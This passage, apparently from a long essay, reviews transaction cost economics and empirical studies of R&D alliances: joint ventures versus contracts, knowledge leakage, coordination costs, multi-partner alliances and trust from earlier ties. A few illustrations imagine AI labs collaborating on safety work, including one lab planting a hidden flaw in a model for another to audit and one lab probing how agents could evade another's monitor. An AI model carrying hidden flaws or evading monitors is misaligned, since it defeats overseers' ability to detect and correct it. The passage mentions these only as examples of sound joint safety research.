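The curves also depend on where and when the firms operate. Williamson treats the institutional environment as a set of parameters that change the relative costs of the three structures. These parameters include property rights, contract law and the strength of reputation. Patent law is one such parameter for research alliances.

If news of cheating starts to spread quickly through an industry, a firm that exploits one partner risks losing others, so contracts become safer. If this lowers the slope of the contractual alliance's line from 1.5 to 1.4, the threshold between contract and joint venture rises from *k* = 2 to *k* = 2.5. Some partners that previously needed a joint venture can now use a contract.

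Weak institutions do not automatically favour joint ventures, because joint ventures depend on institutions too. Yadong Luo, whose work Foss describes, studied 188 foreign joint ventures in an emerging market and found more opportunism where partners struggled to verify information and where the law was hard to enforce. Both relationships were stronger for ventures that depended more on the host country and weaker in fast-growing industries. The growth result fits Williamson's condition for cooperation, since a partner in a growing industry has more future business to lose.

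Luo also predicted that structural instability in an industry would increase opportunism, but does not list this among the findings. This gives some support to Foss's doubt about counting disturbances, although Foss also objects that the link between disturbances and Luo's legal and informational measures is unclear. Luo's study covers only joint ventures, so it cannot show whether contractual alliances would have suffered more opportunism under the same conditions.

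### What the tests find

In *A Systematic Assessment of the Empirical Support for Transaction Cost Economics*, Robert David and Shin-Kap Han (2004) examined 308 statistical tests from 63 articles. The results were mixed overall, with reasonable support for the theory's predictions about asset specificity and considerably less for those about uncertainty. Researchers also disagreed about how to measure the theory's main concepts.

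The weak results for uncertainty do not necessarily refute the theory. If uncertainty matters only when partners are hard to replace, a study that mixes replaceable and irreplaceable partners should find a small average effect. A fairer test is whether uncertainty has more effect when specificity is high. Tadelis and Williamson report that Scott Masten's results from 1984 are consistent with this. But if a theory predicts that uncertainty can push firms towards hierarchy, towards the market or in neither direction, researchers must specify in advance which case applies, or almost any result will fit.

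David and Han counted how many tests supported each prediction. This count does not measure the size of the effects, and it gives small and large studies equal weight if each contributes one test. A meta-analysis combines the effects themselves. Inge Geyskens, Jan-Benedict Steenkamp and Nirmalya Kumar (2006) published one, *Make, Buy, or Ally*, but they compared alliances with making something in-house or buying it. Even a large effect of asset specificity on that choice would not show at what point partners should switch from a contractual alliance to a joint venture.

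*Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances* (2000) offers more direct evidence because it examines when alliance partners renegotiate their contracts. Firms tended to change an alliance's governance when the structure they had chosen did not suit the transaction, and asset specificity affected both the original design and later changes. This is what discriminating alignment predicts if firms correct their mistakes. These findings show that managers act as though fit matters, but not whether better-matched alliances perform better.

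### The joint-value objection

The cost curves are based on the assumption that every structure produces the same thing, so partners need only find the cheapest. Zajac and Olsen (1993), in *From Transaction Cost to Transactional Value Analysis*, reject this assumption for alliances. They describe two firms with complementary skills that are trying to launch a new product before their competitors. One structure requires a large committed investment but would get the product to market much sooner. The firms may rationally choose it even if it exposes them to more opportunism and friction, because being first is worth more than the extra cost.

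To put invented numbers on their example, suppose a contractual alliance would create a joint value of 100 with transaction costs of 10, while a joint venture would create 130 with transaction costs of 25. Partners that minimised transaction costs would choose the contract and net 90, while partners that maximised joint value would choose the venture and net 105.

Zajac and Olsen also criticise transaction cost economics for taking the viewpoint of a single firm. A buyer deciding whether to acquire its supplier can ignore the supplier's transaction costs, but two firms planning a joint venture must both want it, so it is unclear whose costs they should minimise. This criticism applies more to the simple make-or-buy model than to later ones. Tadelis and Williamson, for instance, maximise the total surplus of buyer and supplier, and count production costs as well as adaptation costs.

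The point about value is harder to dismiss. A small difference in value can outweigh a good deal of hazard, although the threshold can account for this if partners subtract any extra value a joint venture creates from its cost. If the venture in the earlier example created just 0.5 more value than the other structures, its net cost would fall to 3.5 + *k*, and it would beat the contract whenever *k* exceeded 1. Below *k* = 1.25, the market would be cheaper than either, so the contractual alliance would never be the best choice.

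Zajac and Olsen concede that it is an empirical question which consideration usually dominates. Their approach is also harder to test, because an observer can nearly always explain an expensive structure afterwards by saying that the partners must have expected more value from it. Explanations based on transaction costs got a bad reputation for the same fault. Partners can avoid this problem by stating beforehand what a joint venture would let them produce that a contract would not.

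### Can controls provoke cheating?

In *Bad for Practice*, Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran (1996) make the more radical objection that a firm's response to the risk of opportunism can increase that risk, which the cost curves treat as given. People who work under close surveillance may conclude that their superiors distrust them, lose their commitment to the organisation, and start to cheat when nobody is looking. Managers then see the cheating as proof that they need more control, even though their surveillance helped cause it.

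If this is right, a joint venture's line on the graph could be steeper than the venture's designers expect. In a group of 100 partners, for example, 10 might cheat without controls, and strict controls might stop 8 of them. But if those controls offend more than 8 of the 90 honest partners (about 9%) into cheating, total cheating rises. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how often controls provoke people who would otherwise have behaved well.

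Hennart, Silverman and their co-authors answer with a comparison from Mikko Ketokivi and Joseph Mahoney. Scholars who study opportunism no more condone cheating than scholars who study insurable risks condone fires. This answers the charge that the theory encourages cynicism, but not the claim that safeguards change behaviour. Insurance can change behaviour too, by making owners less careful about fire.

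A better defence is that some safeguards show more distrust than others. Two firms that take equal shares in a venture accept the same exposure, and neither has to watch the other. Inspecting a partner's laboratory or auditing its engineers' hours is more likely to cause offence. The objection is therefore stronger against surveillance and orders than against a residual claim. Partners can also reduce the offence by applying controls to both sides and agreeing on them before anyone has reason to feel accused.

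## The risk that a partner takes the technology

The cost curves above rise with asset specificity, so they describe a partner that has built something it cannot use elsewhere. In a research alliance, a partner may worry more about sharing technology that anybody could use outside the alliance. If a firm shows another its manufacturing process, the other firm will still know the process after the alliance ends.

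### Why knowledge is hard to sell

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the basic difficulty in a 1962 essay, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Suppose a chemical firm has found a way to run a reaction at a lower temperature and offers the method to a competitor for $10 million. The competitor will not pay for a claim it cannot check. But if the firm explains the method, the competitor can decline the offer and use the method in its own plant.

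A patent eases the problem, because its owner can publish an invention and still forbid others to use it. But much valuable know-how falls outside patents, such as a team's knowledge of which experiments are not worth trying. A confidentiality agreement can cover such knowledge, but the owner may struggle to prove where a competitor got an idea.

Frankort (2013), in *Open Innovation Norms and Knowledge Transfer in Interfirm Technology Alliances*, applies Arrow's point to alliances. Partners would have to describe their know-how in a contract to protect it, and so reveal it to each other.

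In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece argued that when others can copy an idea, the profit tends to go to whoever controls the other things needed to exploit it, such as factories, distribution or servicing. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner, but General Electric and other competitors were better at selling to hospitals, training their staff and servicing the machines, and EMI soon left the business. By this reasoning, a small laboratory with a new idea has more to fear from a large manufacturer that could quickly put the idea into production than from another small laboratory.

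### How leakage differs from hold-up

Asset specificity exposes a firm to hold-up, in which one partner demands better terms because the other would lose too much by leaving. Hold-up is profitable only if the other partner gives in and the relationship continues, whereas a partner that takes technology can profit by ending the relationship.

The two hazards can therefore move in opposite directions. A production method that works in any factory has low asset specificity, so its owner can leave a bad partner without losing the method's value. But that versatility also makes the method worth taking. An alliance at the far left of Williamson's diagram, where *k* is zero and the market appears to have the lowest governance costs, may still have a serious appropriation hazard.

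The remedies also differ. A customer can remove most of a supplier's fear of hold-up by paying for its special equipment in advance, but no such payment can bring knowledge back, and the owner may not notice the loss for years. *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer* (Mowery, Oxley and Silverman, 1996) repeats an American executive's complaint about a 20-year alliance with a Japanese firm: "They learned the business from us, mastered our process technology". The former partner had become a competitor outside Japan. The paper warns that such stories may not be typical, and that a firm can absorb a partner's technology only if it already has considerable expertise.

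### Which alliances use equity

If contracts protect knowledge poorly, we would expect firms to add ownership where leaks would be hardest to prevent. Gary Pisano's *Using Equity Participation to Support Exchange* (1989) was an early test of this idea in biotechnology collaborations. Equity links in that industry include minority stakes, so the test doesn't only compare contracts with joint ventures. Partners were more likely to use equity when their collaboration combined R&D with other activities than when it covered only R&D. Pisano also argued that equity brings stronger duties of disclosure, which help partners monitor each other. But a stake in a young biotechnology firm also gives it cash, so some of these links may have been meant more to provide finance than to prevent opportunism.

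Oxley's 1997 article uses a finer, three-step scale that rises from unilateral contracts, such as one-way licences, to bilateral contracts, such as pooling contracts, and then to equity alliances. Under a bilateral contract, each firm can retaliate if the other cheats, so the two have in effect exchanged hostages.

A contract protects technology only if the partners can specify what each may use, monitor compliance, and enforce the terms. Oxley expected firms to choose more hierarchical structures as these tasks became harder, and used visible features of an alliance as proxies for the difficulty. An agreement that covers several technologies or product lines is harder to specify and monitor than one for a single product. An alliance that mixes activities, such as development and manufacturing, has more terms to settle. A third partner adds another firm to monitor. Enforcement depends partly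 on national law, which Oxley later studied by comparing patent protection across countries. In the 1997 results, alliances with mixed activities did tend to have more hierarchical structures, in line with Pisano's finding.

*Organizational Choice in R&D Alliances* (Sampson, 2004) tests similar features on 232 alliances that American telecommunications equipment firms formed with domestic partners between 1991 and 1993. Only 15 were joint ventures and the rest were contracts. Sampson used a probit model to estimate how each feature changes the chance that partners choose a joint venture.

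The effects can be large, although they start from a low base. For two firms whose patents have nothing in common and which plan only joint research of middling ambition, Sampson's coefficients imply a 1.4% chance of forming a joint venture. That chance rises to 7.6% if they also plan to manufacture, market or supply the product together, to 6.7% if they instead aim at next-generation technology, and to 23% if they do both. The coefficients are 0.757 (standard error 0.332) for the extra activities and 0.688 (standard error 0.355) for the more ambitious research, so neither estimate is precise. The coefficient for having more than two partners is 0.233 (standard error 0.421), which is indistinguishable from no effect.

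A much larger sample does show an effect for the number of partners. Frankort and Hagedoorn (2017), in *Characteristics of innovation-driven interfirm alliances, 1957-2006*, analysed 14,377 alliances. Those with more than two partners were 4.5 percentage points more likely to use equity, after adjustment for industry, period, the firms' experience and other features. Alliances that spanned several broad fields of technology were 9.7 points more likely to use equity, and international alliances were 13.2 points more likely.

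These patterns fit the theory, but firms may choose an alliance's structure, scope and number of partners together. Frankort and Hagedoorn draw this idea from *Alliances and performance* (Oxley 2009), a critical look back at the 1997 article. The 1997 article treats scope as a fixed difficulty that firms choose a structure to handle. But a firm that fears leaks may narrow the project instead of forming a joint venture. The broad alliances that remain would then involve partners that trusted each other anyway, and the data would understate how much scope matters. Structure could also affect scope, if partners that already own a company together find it convenient to give the company more to do.

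### Fear of leaks or ease of communication

Partners might also choose joint ventures for reasons unrelated to cheating. According to the knowledge-based view of the firm, which Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander helped to develop, people in one organisation share a language and ways of working, so complex knowledge moves more easily inside a firm than between firms. On this view, two honest partners might still want a joint venture so that their engineers could understand each other.

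To distinguish between the two explanations, Sampson looked at how much the partners' expertise differs. The knowledge-based view predicts that joint ventures become more common as this difference grows, because communication becomes harder. Transaction cost economics predicts that they become more common up to a point and then less common, following the risk of leaks. That risk should rise at first, because each firm has more unfamiliar technology to take, and then fall, because a firm with no relevant expertise cannot absorb what it sees.

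She measured the difference with patents. Let *F* and *G* list how many patents each firm holds in each technical class. The diversity of the pair is

*D* = 1 − (*F* · *G*) / (|*F*| |*G*|)

If one firm has three patents in optics and four in switching, and the other has four and three, *D* is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. If they have no class in common, *D* is 1. Sampson's coefficients imply these chances of a joint venture for two firms that do only research of middling ambition:

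| Diversity of the partners' patents | Chance of a joint venture |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 6.7% |
| 0.88 | 15.9% |
| 0.95 | 7.9% |
| 1.00 | 1.4% |

The rise and fall match the transaction-cost prediction, but the evidence is thin. The curve rests on 15 joint ventures, and the two coefficients that shape it are each only about twice their standard error. In at least half of the alliances, the partners had practically no patent classes in common, so most of the data lie at one end of the scale. The model classifies 93.5% of the alliances correctly, which is no better than guessing "contract" every time. The fall at the end could also occur because firms with nothing in common divide the work so cleanly that they hardly need a joint organisation.

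If Sampson's reasoning is right, engineers at close competitors such as frontier AI labs could use their expertise to absorb one another's unpublished methods quickly, but fewer of those methods would be new to them.

### Whether ownership prevents leaks

All these studies examine which structure firms choose, and firms may choose one that does not work. A joint venture could even increase leaks by putting engineers from both firms in one building.

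Mowery and colleagues studied what alliance partners learned from each other by using patent citations to measure how much the partners' technologies overlapped before and after the alliance. Equity arrangements were associated with more transfer of technological capabilities. But in a substantial number of alliances, the partners' technologies grew less alike, which suggests that each firm relied on the other's skills and specialised further in its own. Greater overlap is ambiguous evidence of opportunism, since partners may have taught each other what they had promised to teach, or one may have taken more than agreed.

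Oxley and Wada (2009), in *Alliance Structure and the Scope of Knowledge Transfer*, distinguished between the two possibilities. They used filings with the Japanese government to compare joint ventures between American and Japanese firms with licences that involved no joint organisation. In joint ventures, more knowledge related to the alliance's purpose passed between the partners, and the Japanese firms built it into their later innovations sooner, but significantly less unrelated technology leaked. If joint ventures merely made communication easier, leaks should have increased along with the intended transfers. Oxley and Wada conclude that the venture's administrative structure limits leaks as well as helping partners transfer knowledge.

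This is the best evidence here that joint ventures reduce the risk and are not just associated with a lower one. Selection bias is still possible, since firms that guard their secrets well may also prefer joint ventures. The evidence is also limited because it compares joint ventures with licences, while firms that want to do research together will usually be choosing between a joint venture and a pooling contract. Like a joint venture, a pooling contract brings engineers together, and it may have its own rules about what they can see.

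The finding is less reassuring for a firm whose main secrets fall within the alliance's purpose. Suppose a firm has knowledge worth 50 that the project needs and other knowledge worth 100. To use invented rates, a licence might pass on 40% of the first and leak 20% of the second, while a joint venture might pass on 70% and leak 5%. The licence would then expose 20 + 20 = 40 and the joint venture 35 + 5 = 40. If the partner can use all the exposed knowledge in competing products, the joint venture protects the firm no better than the licence. It is safer only to the extent that the knowledge it is meant to share would do little harm in a competitor's hands.

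### The decline of equity forms

Theory favours equity joint ventures for research exposed to partner opportunism, but firms have largely moved away from them. Hagedoorn (2002), in *Inter-firm R & D partnerships*, traced new research partnerships from 1960 to 1998. Joint ventures made up practically all of these partnerships in the mid-1960s, about 70% in the mid-1970s and less than 10% in 1998.

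Frankort and Hagedoorn extended the series to 2006 and found that equity forms had stayed below 10% of new alliances since 2001. They counted joint ventures together with research corporations, which are jointly owned companies that only do research. Research corporations have always been rare and account for 113 of the 14,377 alliances.

Biotechnology and information technology, where contracts are common, produced most of the growth in alliances, but this shift does not explain the whole decline. Equity forms also lost ground within individual industries:

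| Share of new alliances using equity | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology and pharmaceuticals | 33% | 22% | 13% | 3% |
| Information technology | 70% | 35% | 11% | 12% |
| Chemicals | 95% | 84% | 32% | 15% |
| Automotive | 41% | 60% | 29% | 28% |
| Food and beverages | 100% | 85% | 40% | 28% |

The number of new equity alliances can also fall. In information technology, it averaged about 46 a year in the 1980s and 23 a year from 2000 to 2006.

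Hagedoorn attributes the decline partly to joint ventures' high organisational costs and frequent failure, and partly to the flexibility of contracts. Firms can run short contractual projects with several partners and end them cheaply, which is useful when technology changes fast. But joint ventures had always been costly, and Frankort and Hagedoorn note that there is little systematic evidence that industries in general became more dynamic. Flexibility also does not readily explain why contracts spread in food and chemicals.

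Firms may instead have learned to write better contracts. If so, the trend away from equity should weaken once the analysis accounts for experience, but it weakens only slightly. Alliances formed between 2000 and 2006 were 62 percentage points less likely to use equity than those formed before 1970, and still 53 points less likely after adjustment for the partners' experience, location and past habits. However, these controls would miss knowledge that spread through a whole industry, such as standard clauses that lawyers carried from one client to the next.

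Frankort and Hagedoorn suspect that institutions played a large part. Intellectual property protection improved in the United States, Japan and Europe. From the early 1980s, American and European competition authorities became more lenient towards joint research and accepted forms of cooperation other than the traditional joint venture. Some firms may also have copied others.

Reputation may also have helped. Frankort studied pairs of allied firms in American information technology from 1980 to 1999 and found that, as alliances became more common in the industry, contracts became better at transferring knowledge relative to joint ventures. He attributes this to a norm of collaboration, under which a firm that cheated one partner risked its standing with others. But the number of alliances measures such a norm only indirectly, and a 1984 law that reduced the antitrust risks of joint research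 took effect in the same period. The improvement was also concentrated in alliances between two firms, so a group of many competitors has less reason to expect that reputation will make a contract as good as a joint venture.

If institutions made contracts safer, the decline fits transaction cost economics, since safer contracts raise the threshold *h*\*. The way alliances are classified may also make the decline look larger than it is. Frankort and Hagedoorn cite Jeffrey Reuer and Shivaram Devarakonda, who found that partners in contractual alliances often add an administrative committee when they expect to need to adapt together. Such an alliance counts as a contract in the statistics, even though it uses one of the joint venture's main controls.

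## The cost of coordinating joint work

Firms may want a committee, or even a joint venture, simply because it makes joint work easier to coordinate. If they choose structures for this reason, some of the evidence that firms use joint ventures to prevent leaks may only show that they use them to organise work.

Coordination costs can change the choice even between partners who trust each other. In the earlier example, a contractual alliance cost 3 + 1.5*k* and a joint venture 4 + *k*, so the venture was cheaper once asset specificity *k* exceeded 2. If coordinating intertwined tasks costs 0.5 more under the contract than in the venture, the venture is cheaper above *k* = 1. If the difference is 1, the venture is cheaper at any *k* above zero.

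### Three kinds of interdependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson classified joint work by how its parts depend on one another.

Under pooled interdependence, each part contributes separately to a common result. If several AI labs sent reports of safety incidents to a shared database, no lab would have to wait for another, though all would suffer if the database were poor. Standard rules, such as a common form for the reports, are enough to coordinate such work.

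Under sequential interdependence, one part's output is the next part's input. One lab might train a model with a deliberately hidden flaw and hand it to a second lab, which tests whether its auditing methods can find the flaw. The second lab cannot start until the first has finished, so the two need a schedule and a clear description of what the first will deliver.

Under reciprocal interdependence, work passes back and forth between partners. One lab might build a monitor to catch AI agents that misbehave while another looks for ways an agent could evade it. Each weakness the second lab finds changes what the first must build, and each new version of the monitor gives the second lab something new to attack. The labs cannot plan this in advance, so they have to keep adjusting to each other. Thompson considered this the kind of coordination that takes the most effort.

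Partners in a pooling contract may well have to adjust to each other every week, so such a contract does not imply pooled interdependence, despite its name. A project's type of interdependence can also change. The incident database, for example, would involve reciprocal work if the labs began to investigate serious incidents together.

### What Gulati and Singh found

Gulati and Singh tested whether coordination costs affect how firms structure alliances, using alliances announced in three industries worldwide over 20 years. They ranked structures by hierarchical control, from joint ventures, which have the most, through alliances with a minority equity stake, to contractual alliances, which have the least. Anticipated coordination costs and appropriation concerns both influenced how much hierarchical control firms chose.

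*Technological flows and choice of joint ventures in technology alliances* (García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Sánchez-Lorda, 2008) compares these results with those of other studies. The paper reports that Gulati and Singh found more hierarchical structures where tasks were more interdependent and where the alliance involved R&D, but no significant effect for the number of partners. This last result fits poorly with a theory of coordination cost, since each extra partner should make the work harder to coordinate. However, six of the nine studies the paper lists on this point found that joint ventures were more common when there were more partners.

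The two motives are hard to tell apart because interdependent work also exposes more knowledge. The lab that builds the monitor has to show its partner how the monitor works, and do so again after every revision. Researchers can include a measure of each motive in the same statistical model, but if their measure of exposure is crude, the measure of interdependence will pick up some of exposure's effect. R&D content could also reflect either motive. Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov (2012), in *The Two Facets of Collaboration*, note that research-heavy partnerships may choose joint ventures because research is hard to monitor, or because research tasks depend on one another in complex and unclear ways.

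A better test would use alliances in which one motive is strong and the other weak. Firms that write a public technical standard together must coordinate closely but need to reveal few secrets. A firm that licenses out an unpatented process reveals a great deal, with very little coordination.

García-Canal and his co-authors partly carry out such a test on 2,853 technology alliances from 1992 to 1999, each including at least one European firm. They classify alliances by the technology that partners bring and by whether the partners do new research. In 1994, for example, 3Dlabs and RenderMorphics agreed to develop a product that combined 3Dlabs' graphics accelerator with RenderMorphics' programming interface. Their work was plainly interdependent, but partners in such an alliance can agree by contract who will own the new inventions, so on this reasoning they do not need a joint venture.

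Joint ventures should be more useful when firms combine existing technologies without new research, because it is hard to tell how much of the profit each technology earned. Corning and Saint-Gobain combined product technology from one with process technology from the other when they formed Eurokera to make glass-ceramic cooktops. Joint ventures should also suit research that starts from scratch, because partners cannot specify in advance how they will use what each contributes. García-Canal and colleagues' results confirmed their hypotheses.

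This counts against the idea that interdependence alone leads firms to form joint ventures, since the alliance between 3Dlabs and RenderMorphics would then have needed one too. However, the categories describe technology, not the division of labour, so two alliances in the same category could differ greatly in how closely the partners' engineers worked together.

### Differences in know-how

The competence view of alliances, which is related to the knowledge-based view that Sampson tested, also predicts more joint ventures where partners' expertise differs. Colombo (2003), in *Alliance form*, tested this prediction on 271 alliances that 67 of the world's largest information technology firms formed with one another between 1983 and 1986. The sample included joint ventures, two-way contracts and one-way contracts, and Colombo used patent counts to measure how close the firms' technologies were.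 Partners were more likely to use equity the more their technologies differed.

Sampson, by contrast, found that joint ventures became more common as partners' patents diverged, then less common as they diverged further. The findings may be compatible. Large firms in one group of industries probably have some technology in common, so few of Colombo's pairs may have differed as much as Sampson's most divergent pairs. But in that case Colombo's result does not favour the competence view over the fear of leaks, because both predict that joint ventures become more common over that range. Colombo concludes that the contractual and competence perspectives complement each other.

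On the competence view, rival AI labs that build similar systems would have little need for a joint venture to help their researchers understand one another. A lab and a firm that makes specialised hardware might have more need for one.

A firm's other alliances can also affect whether it chooses a contract or a joint venture. In *Managing alliance portfolio interdependencies for innovation*, Frankort, Friedmann and Kavusan (2026) studied about 600 R&D alliances that some 140 American-listed biotechnology firms formed between 1996 and 2000. They describe two alliances that looked alike in their activities, scope and partners' experience. Vertex Pharmaceuticals used a joint venture because it could combine the new partner's resources with others from its existing alliances, whereas Interneuron Pharmaceuticals used a contract because it already had access to similar resources through other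 partners.

Firms across the sample followed the same pattern, tending to choose joint ventures for complementary resources and contracts for similar ones. The need for coordination explains the choice of joint ventures well, since combining different resources takes close joint work. But the choice of contracts again involves distrust. Existing partners may worry that the firm will neglect them, use the new partner to bargain for better terms, or let their knowledge leak. The study covers only alliances between two firms, so it cannot show how a group of firms with many outside partners would choose.

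### How honest partners fail

Some studies report that well over half of all alliances fail. Most explanations focus on conflicting interests, but Gulati and colleagues argue that alliances can fail at either cooperation or coordination. They define cooperation as pursuing agreed goals in line with a shared understanding of what each partner will contribute and receive. It fails when interests diverge and a partner shirks, takes more than its share or exploits a stronger bargaining position. Coordination means aligning or adjusting the partners' actions to reach those goals, and it can fail even when interests match perfectly.

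Two honest labs that agree to test each other's models for dangerous behaviour can still coordinate badly. Each may assume that the other will cover a particular risk, so neither does. One lab may finish its tests after the other has released its model. The labs may also count failures differently, one per conversation and the other per task, so they cannot combine their results. Neither lab gains from these mistakes, so the private gain *G* in the earlier condition for cheating is zero. The labs have no reason to cheat even without a hostage, and a larger hostage would not improve the tests.

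Coordination can fail because people underestimate how much one task depends on another, or because they can attend to only a few of the dependencies they do see at a time. Partners from different organisational cultures may disagree about which dependencies matter. Even when they agree on a solution, established routines can prevent them from carrying it out.

The remedies have more to do with organisation than with incentives. Partners can assign tasks and authority clearly, adopt common measures and vocabulary, and appoint people who meet often enough to solve problems as they arise. A joint venture's own managers and staff can help, but staff who still identify with the parent firms that sent them will find it harder to develop common habits. Gulati and colleagues leave open whether looser structures would sometimes do better than hierarchy for work that needs a lot of coordination.

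A detailed contract can also cover roles, information channels and plans for likely problems. Cooperation clauses are often standard legal text supplied by outside lawyers, whereas coordination clauses depend on the task and on what the firms' managers know. Partners who leave the drafting to lawyers may therefore get carefully drafted penalties but a poor plan for the work. Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam found that as partners gained experience with each other, their contracts included more coordination clauses but not more cooperation clauses.

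Concerns about coordination and opportunism can lead to opposite advice. Partners with very different skills depend on each other more, which gives them a reason to cooperate, but their division of labour is also more complex to manage. A firm worried about coordination will want a partner with long experience of alliances, while a firm that hopes to exploit its partner may prefer a novice.

Mistaking one kind of failure for the other can lead a lab to choose the wrong remedy. If a partner delivers its data late because it misunderstood the schedule, the lab may suspect free riding and demand audits. The audits would take time and might cause the resentment that Ghoshal and Moran described, and the schedule would still be unclear. The opposite mistake is to hold more planning meetings with a partner that has already decided to contribute as little as possible.

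Scholars disagree about how to define these terms. Castañer and Oliveira object that most definitions come from work on alliances between firms, often in the same industry, and that some depend on a single theory, such as game theory. A body that also included universities or government institutes might have coordination problems that do not appear in studies of commercial alliances.

### Three or more partners

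Each new partner brings its own interests and adds relationships between firms. Two firms have one relationship, three have three, and six have fifteen. A third partner also makes coalitions possible, so two partners may unite against the other.

Reciprocity also weakens as a group grows. If one of two partners stops sharing its research, the other can stop as well, and only the cheat suffers. In a group of six, a lab that stops contributing to the common database in protest also harms the four labs that kept their word. The group can avoid this by shutting out only the offender, but that is difficult when the results are public or each lab already has a copy.

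Monitoring becomes harder with more partners because the harm from one partner's neglect is spread over the whole group, and it is less obvious who caused it. If a joint study by two labs lacks good data, each lab knows whether its own data were good and can infer whether the other's were. In a study by six labs, a lab that supplied good data still has five others to suspect. Each partner also has less reason to check on the others, since it does all the work of its own checking but shares the benefit with everyone.

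García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Ariño (2003), in *Effectiveness of Dyadic and Multi-Party Joint Ventures*, looked for these effects in a survey of Spanish firms. They asked how fully each of 80 joint ventures, 44 with two partners and 36 with more, had met the responding firm's goals. Two-partner ventures scored higher after adjustment for other features (coefficient 0.80, standard error 0.28). This coefficient implies that if a venture with more than two partners had a 50% chance of reaching a given score, a similar venture with two would have a 79% chance.

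Two-partner ventures and those with more partners also seemed to need different management. Formal controls, taken together, had a significant effect on success only in ventures with more than two partners. The clearest single effect in those ventures came from having a chief executive who had previously worked for one of the parents (1.86, standard error 0.75). A dominant shareholder also seemed to help, though the estimate is less certain (0.92, standard error 0.55). In two-partner ventures, the relationship between the partners mattered instead. Having a competitor as the partner reduced success (−0.88, standard error 0.50), whereas competitors had no clear effect in ventures with more partners.

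The study suggests that in a larger group, a chief executive's knowledge of the work and ability to control what partners contribute matter more than the risk that an executive from one parent may favour that parent. A dominant shareholder similarly has a large enough residual claim to make supervising the others worthwhile, an incentive that no partner has when many hold equal shares.

These results are fragile. Only 99 of 609 questionnaires came back, and the estimates for larger groups fit twelve variables to 36 ventures. The result for chief executives is especially doubtful, because the study describes that variable as either 0 or 1 but reports an average of 1.7. Each questionnaire also records only one partner's view of success. Because every case is a joint venture, the survey cannot show whether larger groups would have done better with a contract.

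Li and colleagues (2012), in *Governance in Multilateral R&D Alliances*, examined that choice of structure in 2,423 R&D alliances, 1,690 with two partners and 733 with more. They drew on social exchange theory, which distinguishes direct exchange between two parties from exchange within a group, where a member may give to one partner and receive from another. Because members of a group cannot count on a direct return, they expected larger alliances to rely more on equity, and their results were consistent with this.

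They then compared two forms of three-partner alliance. In a chain, work passes from one firm to the next. For example, one firm might discover a compound, another develop it and a third sell it. In a net, all three firms contribute to a common effort and draw on the results. Equity was more common in nets, although the difference depended on the scope of the alliance. A chain resembles Thompson's sequential interdependence, and each firm in it can at least inspect what the previous firm delivers. In a net, a firm can draw on the results even if its own contribution was poor.

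Multilateral alliances with the structure the theory predicted also lasted longer than the others. Longevity is an imperfect measure of success, because a research alliance may end when it has finished its work, and a joint venture may survive mainly because it is expensive to close.

The distinction between chains and nets matters for shared safety work because the same labs could organise it either way. A common research team would be a net. If each lab passed its models to the next for testing, the work would form a chain, and a contract might be enough even with several labs. But the comparison covers only three-partner alliances, and a chain of six labs would have more handovers at which the work could stall.

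## Trust built by earlier alliances

A firm that has already seen a partner keep its word may decide that a joint board is not worth setting up. Gulati (1995), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust*, criticised transaction cost economics for treating each alliance as if it were the partners' first. Two firms can form several alliances, and their conduct in one may affect the terms of the next.

### Gulati's test

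Gulati examined about 2,400 alliances that American, European and Japanese firms formed between 1970 and 1989 in biopharmaceuticals, new materials and cars. He used the number of earlier alliances between the same partners as a sign of trust. He then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of an alliance changed the odds that the partners chose equity.

Alliances that included shared research were more likely to use equity, as transaction cost economics predicts. Partners that had worked together before were less likely to use it, and so were partners from the same country. Gulati linked both patterns to trust, although partners from the same country also share a legal system and can enforce a contract more easily.

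*Interorganizational Trust* (Zaheer and Harris, 2006) reports Gulati's finding that earlier alliances without equity had no effect on whether partners used equity in a new one. This fits the trust explanation poorly, because partners under a contract have at least as much opportunity to prove their honesty as partners that own a company together. Since those alliances had no effect, the overall fall in the use of equity probably came from pairs that had shared ownership before. If their earlier venture was still running, it could have served as a hostage for the new alliance, because a partner that cheated in one would have put the other at risk.

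Later studies disagree about whether earlier ties affect an alliance's structure. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2015), in *The devil you know?*, list 17 studies of this question. Four found less use of joint ventures or other equity, three found more, and eight, including Sampson's, found no significant effect. In the other two, the effect depended on the kind of alliance. Gulati's own study and his study with Singh use the same 2,400 alliances, so the support for his finding is less independent than it looks. Zaheer and Harris report the result of the study with Singh with the opposite sign.

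Differences between industries do not fully explain the disagreement. Among 4,344 biotechnology alliances, Darren Filson and Rosa Morales found fewer equity links between partners with earlier ties. Anupama Phene and Stephen Tallman found that earlier ties had no significant effect on the use of joint ventures among 2,552 biotechnology alliances. Equity links can include minority stakes, so partners with earlier ties may buy each other's shares less often but still form joint ventures at the same rate.

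Firms may also repeat whatever structure they used before. García-Canal and colleagues found this in 2,456 two-partner technology alliances that European firms formed in the 1990s. An earlier joint venture between the same partners made another one more likely, while an earlier contractual alliance made a joint venture less likely. This is probably because partners develop routines for running a board or managing a contract, and these are of little use under the other structure. The result of a study that counts all earlier ties together could therefore depend on which structure its firms had used before.

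### What an earlier alliance may stand for

Even where repeat partners use less equity, trust is only one possible reason. They may have become better at writing contracts, or they may behave well because they want to keep doing business together. All three explanations predict fewer joint ventures.

| What the earlier alliance produced | Likely effect on the next contract | If one partner expects to leave soon |
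|---|---|---|
| Trust in the partner's honesty | Fewer safeguards | The partner still keeps its word |
| Skill at writing contracts | More detail | Protection lasts as far as a court can enforce it |
| Future business that cheating would endanger | Fewer safeguards | The restraint weakens |

Selection bias is another possible explanation, because a firm that has been cheated will rarely sign with the same partner again. Most repeat partners are therefore pairs whose first alliance went tolerably well, perhaps because the work involved little risk. Some pairs do return with a grievance, and a count of earlier alliances would still record them as more trusting than two strangers. *Working Together and Working It Out*, a study of 102 contract disputes handled by one European law firm, considers whether past conflicts erode the trust that repeated dealings create and make later disputes harder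 to settle privately.

### The value of future business

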